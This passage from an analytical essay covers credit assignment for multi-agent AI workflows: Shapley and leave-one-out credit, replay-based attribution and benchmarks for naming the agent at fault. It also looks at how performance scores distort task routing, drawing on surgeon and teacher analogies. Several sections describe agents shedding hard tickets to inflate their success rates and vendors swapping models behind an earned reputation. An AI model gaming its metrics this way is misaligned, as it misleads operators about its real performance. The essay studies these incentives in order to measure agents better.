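where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders, $P_r$ is the set of agents that come before agent $i$ in order $r$, and $P_r^{+i}$ is the same set with agent $i$ added. Shapley credits always add up to the team's total gain. They give equal shares to interchangeable agents and nothing to an agent that never makes a difference, and an agent that does harm can have negative credit.

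Leave-one-out credit shows an operator what would happen if one checker were removed and the other stayed. Here nothing would be lost, so the operator can save the cost of one checker. Shapley credit is useful for dividing the 90 points between two vendors. An operator who removes both checkers because each has a leave-one-out credit of 0 loses all 90 points, while one who takes the Shapley credit of 45 as the loss from removing either checker will keep paying for one that adds nothing. After one removal, the remaining checker's leave-one-out credit rises to 90, so the operator should recalculate before removing anything else.

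Shapley credit also doesn't show whether agents are substitutes or depend on each other. If the workflow needed both checkers to reach 90% and always failed with only one, each would again get 45 points. Leave-one-out would give each checker 90 points, because removing either one would lower the success rate from 90% to zero.

The planner and executor from the earlier example fall between these extremes. Replacing planner 2 and executor 2 with planner 1 and executor 1 raised the success rate from 55% to 90%, and the two vendors could claim 30 and 40 points of that 35-point gain. Planner 1 adds −5 points if it is swapped in first and 30 if it is swapped in second, while executor 1 adds 5 or 40. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley credits of 12.5 points for planner 1 and 22.5 for executor 1, which add up to 35.

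In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, which reports no experiments, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose Shapley credit for training teams of language models. They argue that it discourages duplicated work because a duplicate adds almost nothing, but this is true only when the duplicate is added after the agent it copies. The redundant checker still gets 45 points. If its vendor added another copy, each of the three checkers would get 30 points, and the vendor's total would rise from 45 to 60.

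The other drawback is the number of runs required. Leave-one-out for three agents requires testing the full team and three smaller ones, while exact Shapley credit requires testing all seven possible teams. With ten agents, the numbers are 11 and 1,023. Each team has to do enough tasks to give a precise success rate. Analysts can estimate Shapley credit with fewer runs by sampling the orders in which agents join the team, but this adds noise.

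### What takes the agent's place

Removing an agent requires deciding what the other agents receive in place of its output. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the record up to the agent's first turn, then replacing its output with either nothing or the output of a fixed reference model. If the success rate is 90% with a checking agent, 0% with nothing in its place and 80% with the reference model, the checker's contribution is 90 percentage points by the first comparison and 10 by the second.

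A third alternative is another attempt by the same agent. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses this baseline to separate skill from luck in single decisions. If a coin toss decides the outcome regardless of an agent's last move, that move gets no credit even when the agent wins.

Chen and colleagues use the same kind of baseline for teams of language models. At a chosen point in a recorded run, their method has the agent write several alternative messages. It then restores the earlier record, inserts one alternative, and lets the agents downstream finish the task several times. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average result with message $j$, and all $n$ alternatives get the same number of runs, the message's credit is

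$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k$$

If four plans succeed in 4, 2, 1 and 1 of their four runs, the first plan's credit is its 100% success rate minus the other three plans' average of 33%, or 67 points. Such estimates are noisy. If each plan has a true success rate of 70%, a credit based on these 16 runs has a standard deviation of 26 points by the paper's formula.

Chen and colleagues tested reliability on mathematics problems by splitting each message's runs in half, calculating credits from each half, and measuring how well the two rankings of messages agreed. For the first decision in every workflow, they ran four alternatives four times each.

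| Workflow | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.16 |
| Four-turn workflow | 0.46 |
| Four roles, two working in parallel | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.01 |

The reliability falls from 0.64 in the two-agent chain to 0.01 in the ten-agent chain mostly because the variance of the messages' true values drops from 0.077 to 0.003. The noise only about doubles, and its formula contains no term for the number of agents. The first agent in the long chain is a reader, and it hardly matters which of its possible messages it sends. At these variances, raising the reliability to 0.5 would take roughly 65 runs per message instead of the two in each half.

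A reader like this could still be indispensable, because this kind of credit compares an agent's message only with other messages the same agent might have written. Averaged over the messages the agent normally writes, the credit is zero whether the agent is good or bad. To measure one agent's contribution relative to another agent, an analyst would have to draw some of the alternative messages from the second agent.

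Running the alternatives worked much better than predicting their value. In the two-agent chain, credits from four runs per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a separate reference based on 16 runs, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A model that Chen and colleagues trained to predict the values from the same data reached only 0.29.

### Redundancy, repair and influence

In the checker example, the second agent was an exact substitute. More often, the remaining agents partly make up for the missing work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes both problems. If three agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, leave-one-out gives each of them zero credit and Shapley gives each 4.67. When other agents compensate for a removed one, its leave-one-out credit understates what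 it did in the original run.

Their alternative avoids reruns by using a language model to trace each scored statement in the final answer back through the messages to the agents whose work supports it. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points, and either A and B's combined findings or C's work alone is enough to support it. Leave-one-out would give all three agents zero. Shapley credit, applied to these lines of support, gives C 6.7 points and A and B 1.7 each.

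Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions with three agents, few enough to calculate exact Shapley credit by running all seven possible teams. The method needed only one run, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ones, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a language model asked to judge the contributions. But the agents in this test worked without responding to each other, which is the easiest case for reading credit from a single run. We also can't tell from a record of which agent supplied a fact whether another agent would otherwise have supplied it.

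In four more complicated workflows there was no exact answer to compare the credits with, so the researchers damaged each agent's output and measured how far the score fell. Ranking agents by credit gave much the same order as ranking them by how far the score fell under serious damage (an average correlation of 0.87). The exceptions included agents that contributed little content but could make the whole workflow fail if they went wrong. A company deciding where to put safeguards should protect such an agent, even if it deserves little credit.

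*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of influence directly. Its Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker rewrites an agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid response. It then runs the rest of the workflow and measures how much the final output changes in meaning and whether different agents take part. The ranking doesn't measure whether the change improved the output, so an agent that makes every report worse can rank as high as one that makes every report better.

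The method agreed with a slower statistical method on which agent was most influential 76% of the time across 30 workflows. Agreement was 100% where one agent directed all the others, but counting connections between agents did equally well. In plain chains, agreement was 35%, lower than the 48% reached by one measure of connections. Giloni and colleagues suggest using the rankings to decide which agents need a safety filter. Doing so reduced delays by 27% in their test.

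### The person alone or the agent alone

A company that pairs one person with one agent sees their joint result but not what either would have achieved alone. The pairing is worth keeping only if it does better than both the person alone and the agent alone. Every replay with the person alone takes expert time. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes a method called TEAM-DESIGN for choosing which tasks to replay and how.

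The company first runs a small pilot in which the person, the agent and the pair all do the same tasks. From the pilot, it learns to predict how each would do alone. Every later task then gets two probabilities, one for a replay by the person alone and one for a replay by the agent alone, and separate random draws decide whether each takes place. For baseline $j$ (the person or the agent), the probability is

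$$q_j=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_j\,s_j}{\eta\,d_j^2\,c_j}}$$

with a fixed minimum and a maximum of 1. Here $s_j$ is how badly the pilot predicts the result of this kind of task, $c_j$ is the cost of the replay, and $d_j$ is how far the joint workflow's estimated lead over that baseline is from the lead the company requires. The weight $\lambda_j$ shifts effort toward the comparison that is harder to settle, and $\eta$ keeps total spending within the budget. If one task costs four times as much to replay as another that is equally hard to predict, it gets half the probability.

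The replays are then an uneven sample, but the company knows every probability, so it can use the doubly robust method described earlier for router logs, and poor predictions won't bias the result. For each task, the estimated gain over the baseline is

$$\psi_i=T_i-m_i-\frac{R_i}{q_i}\,(Y_i-m_i)$$

where $T_i$ is the joint result, $m_i$ the predicted result of the baseline, $Y_i$ its actual result on replay, and $R_i$ is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if not. Suppose the pair succeeded on a task, the pilot gave the person alone a 60% chance, and the replay probability was 0.2. With no replay, the estimate is 0.4. If there is a replay and the person fails, it is 0.4 + 0.6/0.2 = 3.4. Over many such draws the average is 0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1, which is the true gain on a task where the pair succeeds and the person alone would fail.

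In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, TEAM-DESIGN gave the correct result, that the pair beat both alternatives, 77% of the time. A standard method based only on uncertainty and cost did so 65% of the time on the same budget. When the comparisons were equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did worse than the standard method, at 39% against 44%.

Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed two medical studies, covering six settings and 8,723 readings of chest X-rays or possible melanomas. These studies had recorded all three results, so selective replay was unnecessary. In every setting, clinicians judged the probability of disease more accurately with AI than without it, but less accurately than the AI alone. The gap between clinicians with AI and the AI alone was more than twice its standard error in five of the six settings. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once,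 which may have affected their later judgments, and none of this was routine clinical work. Still, a hospital that compared clinicians only with and without AI would have missed that the AI was more accurate alone.

A coding benchmark designed for collaboration gave the opposite result. People working with the agent solved 31.1% of tasks, people alone solved 18.9%, and the agent alone solved 0.7%. The agent's leave-one-out credit is therefore 12.2 percentage points. If no task gets solved when neither works on it, the agent's Shapley credit is 6.4 points and the person's is 24.7.

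### Naming the agent at fault from the log

Because replays cost money, many developers ask a language model to read the log of a failed run and name the agent responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test this, using 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying these errors from the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments. The highest accuracy by any automated method was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

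Newer methods do better, but how much better depends on where the failures come from. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into a successful run, keeping only the errors that changed the outcome. On the 6,257 text failures in this set, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step of the error 90.9% of the time. On 218 naturally occurring failures in the TraceElephant benchmark, it did so 27.1% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the next-best result.

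RecordRoute learns which words and fragments of text distinguish the faulty step from the others in a run. It probably succeeds on inserted errors because they leave recognizable traces in the text, which natural mistakes often don't. The three general language models in that comparison were older open models, so the strongest current models may do better. However, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) cites research in which leading models were also poor at finding the first mistake. On the original Who&When, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step-level results so far, but step accuracy remains well below agent accuracy.

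Pakhomov and Nijkamp object, more basically, that reading a finished log can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite a study that blamed many failures on poor checking but also found poor checking in many successful runs. A replay can test such a claim by correcting the suspected step and continuing the run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses this way, giving credit only if the proposed change works. *Executable Prefix Values* proposes measuring a partial run by continuing it. If runs continued from just before a step succeed 80% of the time and runs continued from just after it succeed 30% of the time, the step lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points.

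A successful correction doesn't necessarily show that only one agent was at fault. If a planner writes a wrong figure and a checker misses it, correcting either agent rescues the task, just as either of the two checkers was enough to reach 90%. Under Who&When's rule, the planner is to blame because its mistake came first, while Shapley credit divides the blame equally. Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out broken tests and faulty environments first, and recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits several explanations.

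Even perfect fault-finding wouldn't measure an agent's contribution, because it covers only failures and doesn't show whether another agent would have made the same mistake. Counting faults also brings back sorting bias, because an agent that gets the most severe bugs has more chances to fail. Fault-finding is more useful for deciding which step to replay first.

### People, side effects and missing colleagues

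People can't forget the original run when a task is re-run. A reviewer who has already seen one fix knows where the bug is, so they know more when they review the second. A different reviewer avoids this problem but may be stricter. It is probably best to randomly assign each of several reviewers either the original or the replayed version, without telling them which one they have. A language model could replace the human reviewers, but then the result depends on how well it imitates them.

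Actions outside the computer are equally hard to undo. An engineer can restore a code repository but can't take back a refund or an email that a customer has read. In a copy of the system, the replacement agent can write a different email, but nobody knows how the customer would have answered. Replay is therefore most reliable for work that ends in an automatic test and least reliable for negotiation, sales and support.

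Replaying a task from the state just before it also leaves the effects of the agent's earlier work out of the comparison. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correctly repaired code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes. If agent A leaves poor code behind, replaying its latest task with agent B makes B work with that code. To include the damage in the comparison, the engineer has to start the replay before A's first task and have each agent do the whole series.

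Removing an agent in a replay leaves the other agents set up as they were, but a company that had never had that agent would have set them up differently. Suppose a workflow succeeds 90% of the time with a checker and 50% when a replay removes it. If the engineers had known there would be no checker, they would have told the executor to test its own code, and the workflow would have succeeded 80% of the time. The 40-point drop is the effect of the checker failing without warning, but a company deciding whether to renew the checker's contract should use the 10-point drop. To estimate that drop, the engineers should adapt the workflow to the checker's absence as well as they can before running the comparison.

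## When scores decide who gets the work

Once a company uses scores to route tasks, pay vendors or judge staff, those scores influence which tasks each agent gets next, and therefore later scores.

In the earlier example, agent A solved 85% of its tasks and agent B solved 59%, so a manager who trusts raw success rates gives A the hard tasks. The next month, A solves 45% of its tasks and B, with only easy ones, solves 95%. The manager moves the hard tasks back to B, whose rate drops to 54.5% while A's rises to 90%. The ranking reverses every month although neither agent changes. Adjusting for difficulty would end this cycle, but it can't help when a router stops collecting data on an agent.

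### Early luck

Suppose an established agent solves 70% of tasks and has a long record. A new agent gets ten trial tasks, after which the router sends everything to whichever agent has the higher success rate so far. Even if the new agent would solve 80% of tasks in the long run, it has a 12% chance of solving six or fewer of the ten. In that case it gets no more tasks, so its recorded rate stays at 60% or below. For every 1,000 tasks that go to the established agent instead, the company gets about 100 fewer successes, and this loss can't be seen in the log.

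The opposite mistake, overrating a new agent, corrects itself. A new agent that solves 60% of tasks in the long run might solve nine of its ten trial tasks. The router then sends it every task, and after about 20 more, its recorded success rate will typically have fallen to 70%, at which point the established agent takes over again.

A lucky start can still have lasting effects. If two agents are both able to solve 70% of tasks, but one solves eight of its first ten and the other solves six, the first agent's rate will drift down to 70% but will probably never fall below the other's 60%, so it may do nearly all the work from then on. Its users will also learn how to instruct it, which may eventually make it the better choice.

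One remedy is to rank agents by the upper end of the 95% interval for their success rate. For six successes in ten tasks, that interval is about 31% to 83%, so the unlucky new agent would be ranked at 83% and get more tasks. Assigning a small share of tasks at random also keeps data coming in on every agent.

### Surgeons and their report cards

Surgeons can respond to a score by choosing their patients. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues studied the effects of publishing these rates in *Is More Information Better?* (2003).

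Both states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons know things about a patient that no adjustment includes. Even with a fair adjustment, results may vary more for sick patients, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation. Weak surgeons have another reason to prefer healthy patients, because those patients may do almost as well with them as with the best surgeons.

A study of bypass patients alone would miss everyone the surgeons turned away, so Dranove and colleagues also followed elderly patients admitted with heart attacks. Hospitals can't easily choose who arrives in an emergency. They measured prior illness by hospital spending in the year before admission, and compared trends from 1987 to 1994 in the two states with trends elsewhere.

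Prior spending fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states among bypass patients but did not fall among heart attack patients, so surgeons were operating on healthier people. Heart attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before became more likely to get a bypass, but sicker ones did not. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points among the sicker patients, from a base of 9.4%.

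The share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about 1 percentage point, but Dranove and colleagues attribute this apparent improvement to the healthier mix of patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about public reporting, and cites a study in which New York's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But it also calls avoidance of high-risk patients the most consistently documented side effect. In one survey it describes, 66% of New York cardiac surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient whose operation the state did not report on.

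It is less certain how much of the change the surgeons caused. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) notes that patients choose surgeons while surgeons choose patients, which makes the two hard to separate. Healthcare Economist's *Are High-Quality Cardiac Surgeons Less Likely to Operate on High-Risk Patients* (2007) describes research by Glance and colleagues in which good New York surgeons did treat high-risk patients, though they may also have recorded more of their patients as high-risk. Dranove and colleagues warn that they measured only the first few years, and that surgeons may improve their skills over a longer period.

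### Scoring every task that arrives

An AI agent can end up with easier cases even if it has no reputation to protect, because its vendor can set it to hand a ticket to a person whenever success looks doubtful. Suppose an agent receives 70 ordinary tickets and 30 hard ones, and would solve 90% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the hard ones. If it attempts them all, it solves 75. If it hands the hard tickets to a person, its success rate on the tickets it keeps rises to 90%, but it solves only 63.

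Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on everyone with an illness, not only those who had an operation. The equivalent for agents is to count every ticket that reaches the agent, whoever finishes it. If staff solve 60% of the hard tickets, passing them on raises the total from 75 to 81, which is better if the extra successes are worth the staff's time. Counting every handover as a failure would penalize the agent for a sensible decision.

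The choice of whom to score also matters. Yang Zhang found that hospitals in New York did more to match patients to particular surgeons after the state published hospital scores. In Manhattan, this matching declined after the state published surgeons' scores. A hospital gains when its best surgeon takes the hardest patient, but the surgeon may not gain. Scoring a whole team of agents gives whoever runs it a reason to send hard tasks to the best agent. Paying each vendor by its own agent's success rate instead gives vendors a reason to avoid those tasks.

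### Working toward the test

Teachers usually can't turn pupils away, but they can choose which pupils to spend time on. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago schools after reforms in 1996 and 2002 that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. A school gets no credit for helping a pupil who still falls short. Similarly, a support team judged by how many tickets it closes within a day has little reason to work on a ticket that is already late.

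*Screening with Multitasking* (Dinerstein and Opper, 2022) studies New York City's use of value-added in tenure decisions, which began in 2009–10. Teachers who did not yet have tenure raised their test-score value-added by 0.015 to 0.033 standard deviations, but their effects on outcomes that did not count toward tenure, measured by grades, attendance and results in later years, got worse. The extra test-score gains disappeared once the teachers had tenure.

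Test scores still help predict how pupils fare later in life. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked the school records of more than a million children to tax records. Pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value.

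However, Dinerstein and Opper cite work by Jackson and others showing that teachers also affect outcomes that tests don't capture, and that teachers who are good at raising test scores are often not as good at improving those other outcomes. Also, most of the children in the tax study went to school before tests carried high stakes. A commentary on the study, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, mentions the concern that teachers may since have neglected other skills, but adds that their long-term effects could also have grown. A score that predicted later outcomes when nobody's pay depended on it may predict them less well once pay does.

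### Merged code and closed tickets

For a coding agent, the later outcome is whether merged code works. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an agent's merged pull request. Among 4,505 merges with a full 30 days of data, 4.5% needed such a fix. Within the same repositories and period, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

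Among merges, 5.5% of Codex's, 3.7% of Devin's and 3.5% of Copilot's needed a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not test these differences, and the products worked in different repositories. Even if the differences are real, they would change comparisons only a little. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, Codex's merge rate was about 17 percentage points higher than Devin's, and leaving out merges that needed a fix would reduce the lead to about 15.5 points.

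The products differ more in how much work they leave to people. People wrote 38% of the fixes to Codex's merges, or roughly two fixes per hundred merges, and 5% of the fixes to Copilot's, or roughly 0.2 per hundred. Before merging, Copilot's pull requests received more human work. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had given feedback that led to revisions, or had added code themselves, in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests and 1 of 167 from Codex. A merge rate counts each of these merges as a full success for the agent, however much work people did before or after it.

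Counting later fixes also misses faults that nobody noticed. Qi and colleagues measured 30 merged performance fixes and found that nine produced no significant speed-up or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with such fixes also passed on the original code, so they couldn't have revealed this.

A flawed measure does the most harm to a comparison when it flatters one agent more than another. If $m$ is an agent's measured success rate, $v$ is the rate that matters and $g=m-v$ is the gap between them, then

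$$m_A-m_B=(v_A-v_B)+(g_A-g_B)$$

If the gap between the recorded outcome and the real one is the same for both agents, it cancels out when they are compared. If it differs, it can reverse their ranking. Suppose support agent A closes 90 of every 100 tickets, but 20 of those customers still have their problem. Agent B closes 80, and five of those customers still have theirs. A leads by 10 points on tickets closed, but B leads by 5 on problems solved, with 75% to A's 70%. Checking a random sample of 200 closed tickets from each agent would estimate the difference in problems solved with a standard error of about 3 points, which is precise enough to show that A's 10-point lead is false. Counting only the customers who come back would take less work, but it would miss those who give up without complaining.

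Correcting for differences in agents' tasks can also hide differences in their performance. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran automatic quality checks on 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that products differed in how many new problems they introduced, but that these differences largely disappeared after dividing by the size of the change. That suggests no product writes much worse code per line. But an agent that writes twice as much code as a bug requires, and leaves twice as many problems, would look no worse on this measure than one that writes only what is needed.

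### When people inherit the hard cases

Suppose a support team gets 700 easy tickets and 300 hard ones a week. Staff solve 95% of the easy tickets and 60% of the hard ones, or 84.5% overall. The company then gives 600 of the easy tickets to an agent, which solves 90% of them.

| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | Success rate | Average time per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before | 700 | 300 | 84.5% | 19 minutes |
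| Staff after | 100 | 300 | 68.8% | 32.5 minutes |

The times assume 10 minutes for an easy ticket and 40 for a hard one. The staff do each kind of ticket as well as before, but their overall success rate has fallen by almost 16 points and they handle far fewer tickets an hour. They are 5 points better than the agent on easy tickets, yet their overall rate is 69% and the agent's is 90%. A manager who misread the overall rates might replace staff with the agent and give it the hard tickets too.

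Dranove and colleagues report a similar shift in New York and Pennsylvania, where heart attack patients at teaching hospitals became substantially sicker on average after the report cards. They count this as a benefit, because the sickest patients may gain most from the best care. But a teaching hospital's results could then look worse even if its care had not gotten worse.

Adjusting for difficulty helps only if the measure of difficulty works for the hardest cases. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention*, a study of heart patients in England and Wales, warns that a model may underestimate the risk for the highest-risk patients. A cardiologist who accepts these patients will then seem to underperform, and may start to avoid them. In customer support, tickets that an AI agent has already failed to solve are especially hard to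 adjust for, because the problem may be unusual and the customer has lost patience. A company should record which tickets staff received after an AI agent failed, and compare each person's results on them with that person's earlier results on similar tickets.

### Reputation in agent marketplaces

In a market like the one *Agent Exchange* proposes, a public success rate would give agents another reason to decline hard tasks. Buyers would also need to know which version of an agent earned its reputation, because a vendor could build that reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one.

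If a marketplace gives every new agent an average reputation, a vendor whose agent has a below-average reputation can gain by registering it again under another name. If new agents start at the bottom, good ones may never get enough work to earn a better reputation, like the unlucky agent that the router stopped using. The marketplace could instead pay for a set of randomly chosen trial tasks for each new agent, and restart an agent's record when its model or scaffold changes substantially.

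### Imperfect scores or none

A score can be badly wrong about individual agents and still be useful for choosing among them. If true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the scores, the highest-scoring of ten agents will on average be almost 4 points better than one picked at random. Choosing by score is worse than choosing at random only if the scores are negatively correlated with true success rates, as they were when users gave agent D the severe bugs.

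That calculation assumes that using the score doesn't change anyone's behaviour. If vendors respond in ways that lower every agent's true success rate by 1 point, the company still gains almost 3 points, but if the drop is 5 points, the company would have done better without the score. The report cards seem to have left the sickest patients worse off than they would have been without them.

The response to a score can also improve selection. In New York City, teachers who were better at the outcomes the tenure decision ignored raised their test-score value-added the most, which made them more likely to get tenure. Dinerstein and Opper estimate that this recovered 28% of what the city lost in selection by seeing only part of teachers' work. They find that the city benefits overall if teachers stay for between 3.5 and 45 years after tenure. Vendors may replace an agent within months, which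 leaves much less time for better selection to make up for the harm done during the trial.

Without scores, someone still has to decide who gets the work. Before the change, nearly all New York City teachers got tenure after their third year, so the city made little use of what it could have learned about them. A person can consider things that a log omits, such as a worrying crash report or how carefully an agent explains its work. But an engineer who gives up on an agent after one bad week makes the same mistake as the router that stopped assigning work to an agent after ten tasks, and usually leaves no record that would let anyone discover the mistake.

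Imperfect scores are easier to justify for routine task assignment, where a company can keep testing every agent and easily reverse a bad choice. Using the same scores to pay vendors or dismiss staff gives people a much stronger reason to avoid hard cases, so the company needs to count every task that arrives and check a random sample of the results.
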